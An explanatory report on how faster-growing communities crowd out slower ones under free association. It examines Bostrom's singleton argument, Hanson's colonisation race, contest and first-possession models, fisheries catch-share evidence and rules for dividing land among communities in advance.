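# Dividing Resources in Advance and Capping Growth to Protect Slower-Growing Communities

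## Why differences in growth lead to proposals for limits

A free-association framework is a political order in which people may form, join and leave communities of any kind under a few shared rules. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick proposed one as a framework for utopia. It appeals because people who cannot agree on how to live can live apart instead of arguing. But communities grow at different speeds, and over a long enough time the fastest-growing can come to hold most of the people, land and wealth, leaving very little of the variety the framework was meant to protect. This worry has led to proposals to divide resources before anyone claims them, to cap how large a community may become, or to tie each community to a fixed territory.

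The blogger Scott Alexander describes such a framework in some detail in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He imagines a wizard who gives a free ship to any group of like-minded people large enough to start a self-sustaining colony on a newly discovered archipelago. Most colonies write a charter and admit only people who accept it. A central authority, UniGov, enforces the shared rules. Communities may not invade one another, harm others with their pollution, or push their media on neighbours who do not want it. Every child takes a class about the other communities, and anyone who wants to leave gets a free ticket out. None of these rules concerns growth. If anything, they help it, because UniGov also supplies a ship to uninhabited land to any group that gathers enough support, and a larger community can form such groups more often.

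Suppose ten communities of equal size share the archipelago. Nine are happy to stay about the same size. Members of the tenth believe they have a religious duty to raise large families and found new settlements. They break no rules. They invade nobody, their children attend UniGov's class, and any child who wants to live elsewhere does. But they raise four children per couple while their neighbours raise two, and every generation they ask for more ships. If their children stay, after four generations they will outnumber the other nine communities combined.

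Expansionist selection is the rise in the share of communities that grow or claim resources fastest, because they do so and not because their values are better. The example involves no coercion or bad intent. The tenth community may wish its neighbours well, and the arithmetic would be the same if its members had large families because they were fond of children. Its way of life doesn't have to attract anyone either. Gaining members in competition with other communities is at least some evidence that people like living there, but growth through births and settlement is not.

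### The share formula

Let two groups have sizes N1 and N2 and grow at constant rates g1 and g2, so that each size at time t equals its starting size multiplied by e^(gt), with its own g. Dividing one by the other gives

N1(t) / N2(t) = [N1(0) / N2(0)] × e^((g1 − g2)t)

The ratio of the two groups therefore changes by the factor e^((g1 − g2)t), so it depends only on the starting ratio, the gap between the growth rates, and time. If a group with 1% of the population grows 2% a year while the majority grows 1%, the starting ratio is 1 to 99, and the groups are equal when e^(0.01t) reaches 99, which takes about 460 years. After another 460 years, the ratio is 99 to 1.

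| Share of the faster group | Years, if the gap is 1 point | Years, if the gap is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 240 | 80 |
| 50% | 460 | 150 |
| 90% | 680 | 230 |
| 99% | 920 | 310 |

The early part of the curve is misleading because the faster-growing group's share rises slowly. After a century with a one-point gap in growth rates, that group is still less than 3% of the population, and the majority sees little reason to act at that stage.

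Because only the gap between growth rates matters, the same takeover can happen with very different changes in total population. If the groups grow at 2% and 1%, the total is 196 times its original size when they become equal. At 1% and 0%, it has doubled. At 0% and −1%, the group that catches up has not grown, and the total has fallen to a fiftieth of its original size. The problem is therefore separate from overpopulation and can arise even in a shrinking population.

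The formula assumes that growth rates stay constant, that nobody moves from one group to the other, and that resources never run out. All three are false over centuries, and they bias the results in different directions.

Growth rates differ between ways of life, sometimes by a lot. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom cites a 1953 study of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control, whose women had nine children on average. He also cites a 2001 twin study by K. M. Kirk in which Roman Catholic women had about 20% higher reproductive fitness than women of other religions, and university-educated women had 35% lower fitness than women with under seven years of schooling. These studies show that beliefs and habits can open a gap in growth, but each covers only a limited period, so they provide very little evidence about whether any gap lasts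 for 460 years.

Movement between groups can limit the faster-growing group's share of the population. If a fraction m of the faster group's members leave for the majority each year and take up the majority's habits, the faster group's share settles at 1 − m/(g1 − g2). When the growth rates differ by one percentage point, a loss of half a percent a year holds the group at half the population, and a loss of one percent a year stops it from gaining at all. Free exit, which every free-association framework guarantees, therefore limits expansionist selection. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *why i think archipelago is the worst post on slate star*, expects far more people to leave, with any quarrel or looming punishment sending them off to found a new island until most communities consist of one or two people. If so, communities would not hold together long enough for selection to act on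 them, though families with many children would still gain on families with few.

But communities also differ in how many of their children stay. Among groups with equally large families, the one that loses the fewest members grows fastest. Over time, departures slow overall growth less, because the groups that lose the fewest members make up a growing share of the population.

Leaving out resource limits, by contrast, understates the problem. A fixed area of land cannot support a 196-fold increase at anything like a constant standard of living, so at some point one group's growth has to take resources that another group holds or could have claimed. Expanding into space would not remove this difficulty. Bostrom notes that even a civilization that spread in all directions at the speed of light would add resources only at a rate proportional to t², while unconstrained population grows exponentially,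 which eventually overtakes any power of t.

### Bostrom's case for a singleton

The formula worries Bostrom because the traits people value might be the ones that slow growth. He describes two futures. In one, human minds run as software ("uploads"), and competitive uploads hand over more and more of their mental work to specialised modules that do it better, until the economy is full of complex, productive systems, none of them conscious. In the other, consciousness survives, but the life that competes best is unbroken drudgery, with no room for humour, love, art or play. Bostrom calls agents who keep consciousness and such pursuits eudaemonic, and asks what happens to them alongside agents who only maximise their own spread.

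Present experience is a poor guide to the answer, Bostrom argues, because people today are far from maximising their offspring. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and hardly anyone does. Pregnancy and childhood also take a long time. These limits on motivation and biology explain why economies have grown faster than populations for a couple of centuries, raising average income. Uploads could remove both limits. A copy needs no childhood, and Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less. At one doubling a day, the share formula gives about a week instead of 460 years, because a group with 1% of the population needs fewer than seven doublings to match a static majority.

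Bostrom describes two ways eudaemonic agents could lose such a contest. They may run out of resources and die out, or they may survive, even in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of total wealth shrinks towards nothing. The worked example above is of the second, milder kind, since the majority grows 99-fold while its share falls to half. Bostrom still counts the milder outcome as a disaster, because of everything the eudaemonic agents could otherwise have done with the space and matter that others took. He adds in a note that strict enforcement of property rights might confine the damage to resources the eudaemonic agents did not own in the first place. The initial distribution of ownership would then matter a great deal.

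If only some people choose the eudaemonic life, fitness-maximising agents will by assumption outgrow them, even starting from a small minority. Preventing such agents from ever arising looks hopeless to Bostrom, because some people alive now would gladly copy themselves without limit, and new ones could emerge through learning or enhancement unless society banned experiment altogether. The remaining option is to use taxes, subsidies or bans to change the conditions under which agents reproduce, so that eudaemonic agents do best in at least some niche. He doubts that markets alone would protect them, because stronger agents may steal or influence legislation in their own favour, values may drift over generations, and the survival of a way of life is a public good that each person would rather leave others to provide.

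A single community or country cannot apply such a policy for long. Its rivals put into growth the resources it uses to protect inefficient ways of life, so the selection it has suppressed among its own citizens starts again among countries. A country that foresees this may give up the policy before any rival overtakes it. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else, and the agency might be nearly invisible in daily life. A government of the Earth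 would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

Alexander's UniGov shows that a strong enforcer will not necessarily limit growth. Its military is unchallenged among the islands, so it would be well placed to restrain growth, but its rules do not require it to. Bostrom's argument needs a singleton with both the power to alter who multiplies and a policy of doing so. This is much more intrusive than keeping the peace, and mistakes would do more harm. When one state goes bad, its people can emigrate and its neighbours can overtake it or set a better example, but none of these correctives would be available under a bad singleton. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves open whether anyone should now work towards a singleton.

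Bostrom argues only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that competition won't gradually eliminate consciousness and play. In a keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, Beren Millidge argued for more confidence on the grounds that human values are not arbitrary and came out of Malthusian competition. This is a fair point against anyone who treats competition and value as simple opposites, but it gives less comfort about the future, because the conditions that made affection and curiosity advantageous among slow-breeding primates need not hold among agents that copy themselves in an afternoon. Bostrom adds that any observers who look back on their own evolution will find a record of success, however rare such success is, so the record is weak evidence that the success will continue. Expansionist selection requires only that some communities people care about grow more slowly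 than others, even if consciousness and play survive.

### Assadi's evolutionary future

*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (Assadi, 2023) addresses the same worry with a broader definition and a longer list of ways to avoid it. It defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, whether or not the result is good. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied, as well as deliberately created competition, such as elections.

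His historical example is farming. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farmland fed more people per acre, and the larger farming populations tended to win when the two fought over land. Over thousands of years, without anyone deciding that humanity should farm, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. The example fits the formula closely, except that the growing side did use force and won because of its growth.

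Assadi names three conditions, any of which might block such a future. The first is a world government, which could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. It would have to last, since even a million years is only a small part of the time the Earth can still support life. The second is strong multilateral coordination, which could do the same by agreement. In the 1970s, for example, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited licences, divided the water into numbered spots, assigned them by lot, rotated daily, and policed the system themselves. The third is strong defensive advantage, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it, which would let a community ignore its competitors. The Andaman Islanders were in a roughly similar position and kept foraging until ships could reach them.

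Coordination works poorly when one party has no reason to slow down. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes contests that leave every party worse off, such as arms races, from contests that some values lose because of their content. All sides in an arms race have a reason to sign a treaty. His example of the second kind involves a "locust-like" agent that wants only to grow and consume, and so would gain nothing from restraint. Real expanding communities are seldom so single-minded, and many would accept something in exchange for growing more slowly. But a community that regards its growth as a duty is closer to the locust-like agent than to a party in an arms race. Its neighbours could keep pace by having as many children, but they would then lose the way of life they wanted to protect.

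How likely defensive advantage is, nobody knows. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence dominates in space at perhaps 80%, as a personal estimate. Assadi avoids such numbers and offers a way to use one's own. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three conditions, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

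Giving every factor an even chance implies a probability of at least one in eight, while putting each factor at 20% lowers the figure to 0.8%. The "if" is open to doubt, since members who keep leaving can halt a group's growth partway without a world government, a treaty or a wall, although somebody must also enforce the right to leave. Assadi also has doubts about acting on the result, because competitive pressure may be too strong for anyone to stop, and a world government strong enough to stop it could become a tyranny with no outside world to compare it with.

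### Where the three remedies act

The conditions above concern who could restrain expansion. The remedies in the rest of this report concern what the restraint would consist of, and each acts on a different part of the share formula:

- An initial allocation, a division of resources among claimants before anyone occupies or uses them, sets the starting ratio N1(0)/N2(0), counted in resources instead of people, and gives nothing extra for later growth.
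- A growth cap, an enforced upper limit on a community's population, copies or holdings, acts directly on g1 and brings it to zero once the community reaches the limit.
- Territorial binding, a rule that a community may live and grow only within a fixed area, leaves g1 alone at first and supplies the resource limit that the formula lacks, so that crowding at home eventually slows the growth.

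## How a race for unclaimed resources wastes them and rewards the fastest

An initial allocation replaces first possession, the rule that whoever takes an unowned thing first owns it. People have applied that rule to wild game, whales, mining claims, river water, inventions and frontier farms. It is attractive because a judge has to settle only who got there first, and nobody has to decide whose way of life deserves the land. It also costs very little if claimants turn up one at a time. But when many people want the same thing and know that others do too, each has a reason to spend money on getting there first.

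### What a race costs

A contest model associated with the economist Gordon Tullock puts a number on this. Suppose n equal rivals want a prize worth V. Each decides how much to spend on faster ships, earlier departures or more scouts, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of everybody's spending. A rival who spends x while the others together spend Y can expect a net gain of

V × x/(x + Y) − x

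Extra spending pays until V × Y/(x + Y)² has fallen to 1. Equal rivals end up spending equal amounts, so Y = (n − 1)x, and each spends

x = V(n − 1)/n²

With ten rivals and a prize of 100, each spends 9. Together they spend 90, and each can expect a net gain of 1. If they had agreed to divide the prize equally, each would have gained 10. Two rivals would together spend half the value of the prize, and a hundred rivals would spend 99% of it.

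Each of the ten has reason to compete, because a rival who drops out gains nothing, while one who stays in can expect to gain 1. If all ten cut their spending to 5, each could expect to gain 5. But any one of them could then raise its own expected gain to nearly 11 by spending 22, so the lower spending would last only if something held all ten to it.

The algebra is the same if each rival gets a share of the prize in proportion to its spending, instead of a chance at the whole prize. Sharing is closer to what happens when communities spread over empty land. Economists use the term "rent dissipation" for the loss of a resource's value through spending on the race to claim it.

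### Settling land too early

In the contest model, spending only improves a competitor's odds of winning, so a little of the resource's value survives. When the first to arrive is certain to win, a race can use up all of it. The economist David Haddock shows this in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, using a model that Yoram Barzel had built for inventions. Haddock wrote the 1986 paper as a reply to the legal scholar Richard Epstein.

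Some farmers in the East are considering an empty plot in the West. The labour and equipment needed to farm it earn 200 a year in the East. In the West they would earn 10 more each year as the population grows, reaching 200 in some future year, t. The sensible time to move is year t. But from then on, the plot's owner earns a growing surplus over the eastern income for ever, worth 1,100 in year t at an interest rate of 10%. So somebody will move a year early, accepting 190 instead of 200, to claim the plot, and somebody else will move two years early to get there first. The process stops at ten years early, when the farm earns only 100 and the losses before year t, with interest, add up to exactly 1,100. The farmer who wins the plot is no better off than if he had stayed in the East, and nobody else has gained anything.

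Economists disagree about how much of this happened on the American frontier, where homesteaders got land by settling and farming it. Anderson and Hill (1990), in *The Race for Property Rights*, are among the critics who blame homesteading for a wasteful rush. Lueck and Miceli (2004), in their survey *Property Law*, contrast this view with a 1991 study by Douglas Allen, who found little waste and thought that governments often gave land to settlers because they could not protect the title of anyone who bought it. Haddock says that the United States sold or bartered most of its interior and gave little away. The farm example is therefore better evidence of the incentives a race creates than of what happened in the nineteenth century.

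Haddock would prefer that a government claim the land before anyone settles it and auction each plot once it is worth using. Bidders then pay the expected surplus to the treasury, and nobody gains by arriving early. An initial allocation also removes the incentive to arrive early, but the surplus goes to the holders of shares. A farmer who already owns the western plot waits until year t to use it.

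Haddock argues that ownership can't be assigned in advance for things nobody can yet describe. A monarch in the 1700s, for example, could not have auctioned the radio spectrum. He therefore accepts first possession for discoveries and inventions, but with a time limit, as in patents, to make the prize smaller and the race for it less intense. Distant stars look more like the western farm than like the spectrum in the 1700s, because astronomers can already list them, although they can't know which features of a star will matter most to people able to reach it.

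His other limit concerns who assigns the land. First possession already depends on somebody strong enough to enforce it, and Haddock points out that the Normans knew the Saxons had reached England before them and took it anyway. If the power to hand out land is itself valuable, governments will race to hold that power, much as claimants race for land. Agreeing on a division before the land is worth much helps, because there is less to fight over.

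### Where first possession works well

Waste is greatest when the rivals are alike. Lueck and Miceli model a resource whose yearly yield grows at a rate g, where claiming it costs C once and the interest rate is r. A lone claimant waits until the yield reaches rC, enough to cover the interest on the cost of claiming. Equal rivals race to claim it earlier, when the yield is only (r − g)C and the claim is worth exactly what it costs. With interest at 5% and growth at 2%, they claim it about 26 years too soon.

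If one claimant can stake the claim at a lower cost than everyone else, she doesn't have to claim it as soon as she would break even. She can wait until just before her nearest rival would break even, and she keeps the difference between his costs and hers. There is no race if her advantage is so large that nobody else could profit. There is also no race if the claimants know one another's costs, because those who are bound to lose don't compete.

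Lueck (1995) argues in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* that legal rules tend to exploit differences between claimants by awarding ownership at the point where those differences are greatest. Nineteenth-century whalers had such a custom for sperm whales, which fought back. The crew whose harpoon struck first owned the whale as long as they kept up the chase, so other crews had no reason to join in. The advantage must be hard to copy, though. If rivals can buy the same low-cost methods, they become equal again, and some of the waste shifts to spending on those methods.

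Racing can also produce useful knowledge. Leonard and Libecap, in *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource*, study the rights to river water in 18 western US states, which go to whoever first diverts the water and puts it to use. Nobody knew in advance where the best places to divert a river were, and the rule gave people a reason to look. Rights also took little work to define, because a claimant had to describe only one diversion. Leonard and Libecap judge the system efficient compared with the alternatives available at the time. The economist David Friedman, in *Property Rights in Space*, similarly suggests that it might make sense to let whoever lands on an asteroid own it, because asteroids are too numerous to run out soon and knowledge of what one contains is valuable.

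These are good arguments if the aim is to get resources into use at low cost. A slow-growing community worries instead about who ends up with them, and unequal rivals make that problem worse. The contest model shows this with two rivals competing for a prize of 100, one of whom gets more speed for each unit of money.

| The stronger rival's advantage | Total spent on racing | Stronger rival's expected share of the prize | Stronger rival's net gain | Weaker rival's net gain |
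|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 2 to 1 | 44 | 67% | 44 | 11 |
| 10 to 1 | 17 | 91% | 83 | 1 |

The bottom row is the best by the economists' measure, because only 17 is wasted, but the worst for variety among communities, because the weaker side ends up with almost nothing. Waste and expansionist selection are separate harms, and a rule can reduce one while increasing the other.

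The table also shows who would agree to divide. An equal division gives each side 50. A rival with a 2-to-1 advantage expects only 44 from racing, so it should accept. Above an advantage of about 2.4 to 1, the stronger side expects more than 50 and would rather race, so an equal division requires either offering it something more to consent or having someone who can overrule it. The best time to propose an equal division is before anyone knows which side will be faster.

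### Hanson's burning commons

The economist Robin Hanson's unpublished paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models such a race across space. Hanson was trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. His model treats space as almost empty, with scattered "oases" such as stars. A "seed" is a craft that can found a colony at an oasis, and whoever lands first keeps the oasis. The colony grows and uses what it has gathered to launch more seeds towards other oases. Seeds can fail on the way or hit dust and cosmic rays, but each one that lands at an empty oasis repeats the process.

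A colony has several choices to make. It decides how long to grow before launching, how far to send its seeds, how fast they fly and how much protection they carry, which Hanson calls hardness. The average number of its seeds that survive to reach the next oases is

G = R/(C × A)

where R is the resources the colony has gathered by launch, after paying for the launch site, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number of seeds it must send for one to survive. A colony with resources of 1,000, seeds that cost 1 each and a survival rate of one in 500 has a G of 2.

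At the leading edge of the expansion, every oasis is still empty. A line of colonists advances at an average speed equal to the distance between successive colonies divided by the time between landings, which includes the years spent growing. If colonies at the leading edge have a G of 2, one of them could launch earlier, with half the resources and half as many seeds, and still expect one to survive. Its descendants would do the same, gaining a little ground each generation until they became the leading edge. A line with a G below 1 dies out on average, so launches get earlier only until G falls to 1. At that point, one seed from each colony survives on average, and the rest of what the colony built has gone into seeds that never arrive.

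Only the fastest strategies stay at the front. Colonists who spend an extra century on music, cathedrals or their children's education reach the next oasis a century after somebody else has taken it. Hanson assumes that values vary or can change, that colonies are free to act on them, that the expansion lasts long enough for small differences to add up, and that nobody enforces ownership of empty oases. He doesn't need to assume that most colonists care only about speed. This is expansionist selection, which here favors colonists who cover more distance, just as it favored those with more births among the ten communities of the archipelago.

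Colonies are under extreme pressure to make seeds that survive the flight. If the risk per unit of distance is constant and one plain seed in a trillion would survive, halving the risk raises the odds to one in a million. A colony would therefore spend up to a million times as many resources on each tougher seed. Halving the risk again raises the odds to one in a thousand.

Chance delays make some colonists fall behind the front, and most of the colonised volume eventually lies behind it. Because others have taken the good oases, these colonists stay longer at each stop, accept worse oases and use more resources to find out which ones are free. Hanson assumes that colonists keep their ancestors' preferences, so those who fall behind still hurry to catch up, and those left at an oasis after the main launch also want to leave as soon as possible.

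Hanson compares the expansion to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Colonists use up whatever supports rapid growth and put it into seeds. Resources that take too long to yield a return, such as starlight and stellar mass, stay almost untouched, and hardly anyone remains to use them. He uses this to explain why a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars found surrounding matter blocking less than 1% of each star's light. But we would expect the same result if no civilisation had ever passed through, so the survey doesn't help decide whether his model is right. He also expects a visible wall of colonising activity somewhere in the distance, and nobody has seen one.

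The waste and the advantage to the fastest both result from missing property rights. Hanson thinks that rights to empty oases would be especially hard to enforce when seeds travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, so he assumes there are none. If every oasis already had an owner, a colony would gain nothing by arriving first and could stay home for another thousand years without losing anything. He lists property rights and other forms of coordination among colonies as subjects for later work, and Hanson (2008) attributes the outcome to how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. He has also debated with Wei Dai whether anybody could catch violators.

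### How much would be lost

In Hanson's selection effect, a community's values matter only if they change its behavior. A patient community that cares about music could launch seeds as fast as anyone else's, with instructions to stop racing once no unclaimed galaxies are in reach. The instructions would weigh almost nothing. If they slowed a seed by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. Because the universe is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies are reachable, so the race ends before such tiny differences can matter. Slow communities could therefore keep their values by waiting billions of years to act on them. That would require great discipline, and the resources spent on racing would still be lost.

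Hanson also concedes that he has hardly considered slower waves of colonists who follow the first and use the resources it left behind. Those resources would go to slow-growing communities, but a wave moving at less than 79% of the first wave's speed would reach less than half the volume.

The size of the waste is also uncertain for physical reasons. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay on governing space settlement, calls it "pretty unclear" because nobody knows whether colonists could quickly harvest most of a star's energy to speed up their probes or launch more of them. In the essay's worst case, racing could use up much of the available value and favour "locust" communities, much like the agent in Carlsmith's example. The essay proposes anti-racing rules for every departing probe.

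Rough arithmetic shows why the answer could go either way. Bringing a thousand-tonne probe to 99.9% of the speed of light takes at least 2 × 10²⁴ joules, which the Sun gives off in about five thousandths of a second, so a colony would have to launch an enormous number of probes to use up a star. But small gains in speed make a big difference over long distances. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times the energy and saves nine million years on a journey of a billion light-years. How much energy rivals would use depends on how many extra probes would still improve their chances, which nobody knows yet.

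Forethought's uncertainty is about waste. It gives less reassurance about selection, because even a cheap race goes to the fastest.

### Evidence from fishing quotas

Fisheries provide the best evidence on whether shares end a race. Fish in open water belong to whoever lands them. A government can limit the total catch for a season, but crews then race to land as much as possible before the fleet reaches the limit. Catch shares give each crew, community or cooperative a fixed fraction of the total in advance.

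Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, collected records for 11,135 commercial fisheries from 1950 to 2003. By 2003, 121 of them had adopted individual transferable quotas, which are catch shares that the holder can sell. The researchers counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest recorded catch up to then. About 27% of the world's fisheries were collapsed in 2003, and the proportion among fisheries with quotas was about half that among the rest.

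Governments did not pick the 121 quota fisheries at random. Many are in places such as Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, and a government able to run a quota system may also be good at managing fish in other ways. Costello and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the ecosystems and types of fish that had quotas somewhere, then matched quota fisheries with similar ones without quotas, then compared each fishery with itself over time. In a simple regression, quota fisheries were 13.7 percentage points less likely to have collapsed. With matching, they were about 7 points less likely, and each further year under quotas lowered the probability by roughly another half point, about enough to offset the yearly rise in other fisheries. Before they adopted quotas, these fisheries had been heading towards collapse much like the others, which makes it more plausible that quotas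 caused the difference.

The results should still be read with caution, partly because the study measures catches rather than fish stocks, for which no global database existed. Catches can fall for reasons other than a shortage of fish. Costello and colleagues think this exaggerates the number of collapses and so makes their test conservative. Their estimate that only 9% of fisheries would have collapsed by 2003 if all had switched to quotas in 1970 is extrapolated from about 1% of fisheries, in places able to enforce quotas. They warn against treating the results as a blanket endorsement of quotas.

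The study's main weakness as evidence for dividing resources is that a quota system both limits the total catch and divides it among holders. Some of the comparison fisheries may have had neither, so the study can't show how much of the benefit comes from the division alone. Collapse is also only an indirect sign of racing.

Season length is a more direct measure of racing, because a racing fleet reaches its catch limit sooner. In *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) compared each of 39 US fisheries that had introduced catch shares with a matched fishery that had not, before and after the change, and found that catch shares lengthened seasons. This is closer to what the contest model predicts, since crews with a guaranteed share of the catch have less reason to hurry. But the evidence comes from a single country with a working fisheries authority. Boats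 displaced by the shares may also have moved into the comparison fisheries and shortened the seasons there, which would exaggerate the effect. A longer season does not by itself show that crews earned more.

A fishing quota is a modest version of an initial allocation. The holders are crews and firms under a government that can fine them, and fish stocks replenish every year. The studies support the claim that people race less when racing gains them nothing, but they provide no evidence about communities that regard their own growth as a duty.

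### What a division removes and what it leaves

In the contest model, spending is worthwhile because it increases a community's share of the prize at its rivals' expense. After a division into tenths, each community has its tenth whatever it spends on ships, so the best amount to spend on racing is zero. A community that reaches its holding early can still start using it early, but it no longer takes anything from a neighbour. In the worked example, the 90 that ten rivals would have spent on beating one another can be used for something else.

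Dividing resources in advance removes the reward for speed only for the resources it covers. A resource that nobody thought to list, or that becomes valuable after an unforeseen invention, is still open to the first arrival. People can also race to qualify for larger shares if shares depend on past use. Lueck and Miceli note that governments have usually based fishing quotas on past catches, which rewards whoever fished most before the rules changed.

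Dividing resources fixes each community's share of them but doesn't change how fast communities grow. In the archipelago example, suppose each of the ten communities gets one tenth of the land. After four generations, the tenth community outnumbers the other nine combined but still has 10% of the land, so each of its members has a sixteenth as much as a member of a neighbouring community. The tenth community then has strong reasons to buy land, call for a new division or cross the boundary.

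The race can also start again among people who share land. Lueck and Miceli describe groups that own a pasture in common, exclude outsiders and let every member graze animals there. Such a pasture is worth more than one open to everybody, but each member still grazes too many animals because the others bear part of the cost. A community that gives every household equal access to its land in this way rewards its largest and fastest-growing families at the expense of the rest.

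## Who gets a share and how it is measured

Dividing resources in advance removes the reward for speed, but someone still has to decide who gets a share and how large each share is. People who expect a division will try to qualify for a larger share before it happens, and how they do this depends on the rule for allocating shares.

Suppose three communities have to divide 1,000 units of empty land. Ash has 600 people and a total wealth of 200. Birch has 300 people and the same wealth. Cedar has 100 people and a total wealth of 600.

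| Rule | Ash | Birch | Cedar | What it rewards beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per person | 600 | 300 | 100 | Growing through births, recruits or copies |
| Equal per community | 333 | 333 | 333 | Splitting into more communities |
| By existing wealth | 200 | 200 | 600 | Being rich on the day of the division |
| Auction | 500 | 125 | 375 | Saving up to bid |
| Lottery for all the land | 60% chance | 30% chance | 10% chance | Collecting tickets |

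In the auction, Ash bids everything it owns because its members believe they have a duty to settle new land, while Birch and Cedar each bid a quarter of their wealth. In the lottery, every person holds one ticket.

### What each rule rewards

An equal share per person is easy to defend, because nobody has to explain why one person deserves more land than another. But it favours populous communities and gives every community a reason to grow before the count.

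Equal shares per community protect small groups. Cedar's members get 3.3 units each, while Ash's get a little over half a unit. But Ash can split into three communities of 200 before the division. Each of the five communities then gets 200 units, and Ash's former members hold 600 in total. A free-association framework can hardly forbid this, since it lets people form new communities whenever they like. A minimum size of 100 doesn't help much. Ash would split into six communities and Birch into three, and the result would be the same as an equal division per person.

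Dividing by wealth favours Cedar, and the advantage might last. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that once AI does all the work, including founding companies, nobody will be able to rise by working. Everyone will have about equally good investment advice, so all fortunes will grow at the same rate and each person's share of total wealth will stay roughly fixed. Inequality may also grow sharply just beforehand, because shares in AI companies could rise by orders of magnitude. Dividing space by wealth at that moment would extend the gaps to everything in it, and people who saw this coming would have a reason to take reckless risks to be rich in time. The post *on owning galaxies* rejects the whole picture on the grounds that AI company shares will probably never buy moons and galaxies. That objection affects the other rules too, since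 any share of land is worthless if nobody respects property.

Bargaining power is harder to measure, because it depends on what each side could get without a deal. In the contest model's 10-to-1 race, for example, the two sides would gain 83 and 1 and waste 17. If they negotiate instead and split that 17 evenly, the stronger side gets 91 and the weaker side gets 9, the same shares the race would have given them before subtracting the waste. Dividing by bargaining power therefore ends the waste but leaves expansionist selection as strong as before, and it rewards whatever makes a side more dangerous before the talks.

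An auction reflects both how much people want the land and how much they can pay. Ash has a fifth of the wealth and ends up with half of the land, so an auction can favour a community with a mission to expand over a richer one that has no such mission. The organisers can soften this by sharing the proceeds. The three communities pay 400 in total, so an equal split would return 0.4 to each person. Birch, which paid 50, would receive 120. But Ash would receive 240, more than it paid, and could bid even higher by borrowing against that money.

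Lotteries favour nobody in advance and suit things that people can't split. The fishers of Alanya drew lots for their spots and then rotated them, so bad luck in the draw lasted only a day. A single draw for a continent or a star would be far harsher on the losers. Lotteries also reward people who can hold more tickets. When the US government gave away cellular telephone licences by lottery in the 1980s, it received hundreds of thousands of applications, many from people who did not plan to run a network.

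### The base date

Unequal growth causes the most trouble when shares are set by head count. Suppose two communities of 100 people divide 200 units of land equally per person, so each community gets 100 units. If one community doubles before the count, there are 300 people. The larger community then gets about 133 units and the other gets about 67, a third less than it would have had, although it did nothing differently.

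If the growing community has N members by the day of the count, it receives

200 × N/(N + 100)

This has the same form as the contest model, with people in place of spending. Near N = 100, each extra member adds about half a unit to their community's share. If both communities double, each still gets 100 units, but each person has half a unit instead of one.

The growing community's members don't become richer as individuals. When only their community doubles, each of them gets two thirds of a unit, the same as each of their neighbours. A community that cares about its standard of living therefore has little reason to grow just to raise its count, but one that cares about its numbers or its total land has a strong reason, and these communities are the most likely to grow quickly anyway.

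Human births take time, but Bostrom thinks a community of uploads could double every day. At that rate, 100 members with a week's notice could become 12,800, and their community would get 198 of the 200 units.

The usual remedy is to count claimants as of a base date, so that people or copies added later bring their community no extra share. The date has to come before anyone expects the division, because announcing a count ten years ahead gives communities a reason to grow until then. The safest choice is a date that has already passed when negotiations begin, though communities that have grown since then will argue for a later one.

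An early base date disadvantages people born after it, because they can get a share only by inheriting it from earlier people. Suppose the two communities receive 100 units each, one for each person, and one community then doubles twice while the other stays the same size. A child in the growing community can expect a quarter of a unit, and a child in the other a whole one. As intended, growth no longer takes anything from the neighbours, but the child has less because of a decision that parents and grandparents made.

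Some later people have nobody to inherit from, such as a digital mind that a company might build after the base date. Dissenters who leave to found their own community would similarly have no land if it all belongs to the community they left, even if they have a right to leave. If shares belong to individuals, people can take their shares with them. This makes leaving easier, but it also means a community's land can shrink as its members leave.

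### Singer's population figure

The philosopher Peter Singer addressed a similar problem in *One World* (2002), which proposed dividing the carbon that countries may emit into equal shares per person. If a country's allowance rose with its population, a growing country would gain at the expense of the others, so Singer wanted to tie each allowance to a fixed population figure. Using the current population would disadvantage countries with many young people, whose populations will keep growing for decades even if families are small. He suggested using a forecast of each country's population at a future date, such as those the United Nations publishes.

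Suppose two countries have 100 people each, and forecasters expect the younger one to reach 150 while the older one stays at 100. If an allowance of 200 units were shared in proportion to forecast population, the younger country would get 120 and the older one 80. If the forecast is right, everyone gets 0.8 units. If the younger country grows to 200 instead, its citizens get 0.6 each, and if it stops at 120, they get a full unit each. The older country keeps 80 units in every case, so only the younger country's citizens lose when it grows more than forecast or gain when it grows less.

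Forecasts work less well if communities want different numbers of children. In the archipelago example, a forecast that included four generations of the tenth community's growth would give it 64% of the land before any of those children were born. To avoid this, forecasters would have to count only the growth that follows from the ages of people already alive and assume that future families will be the same size everywhere.

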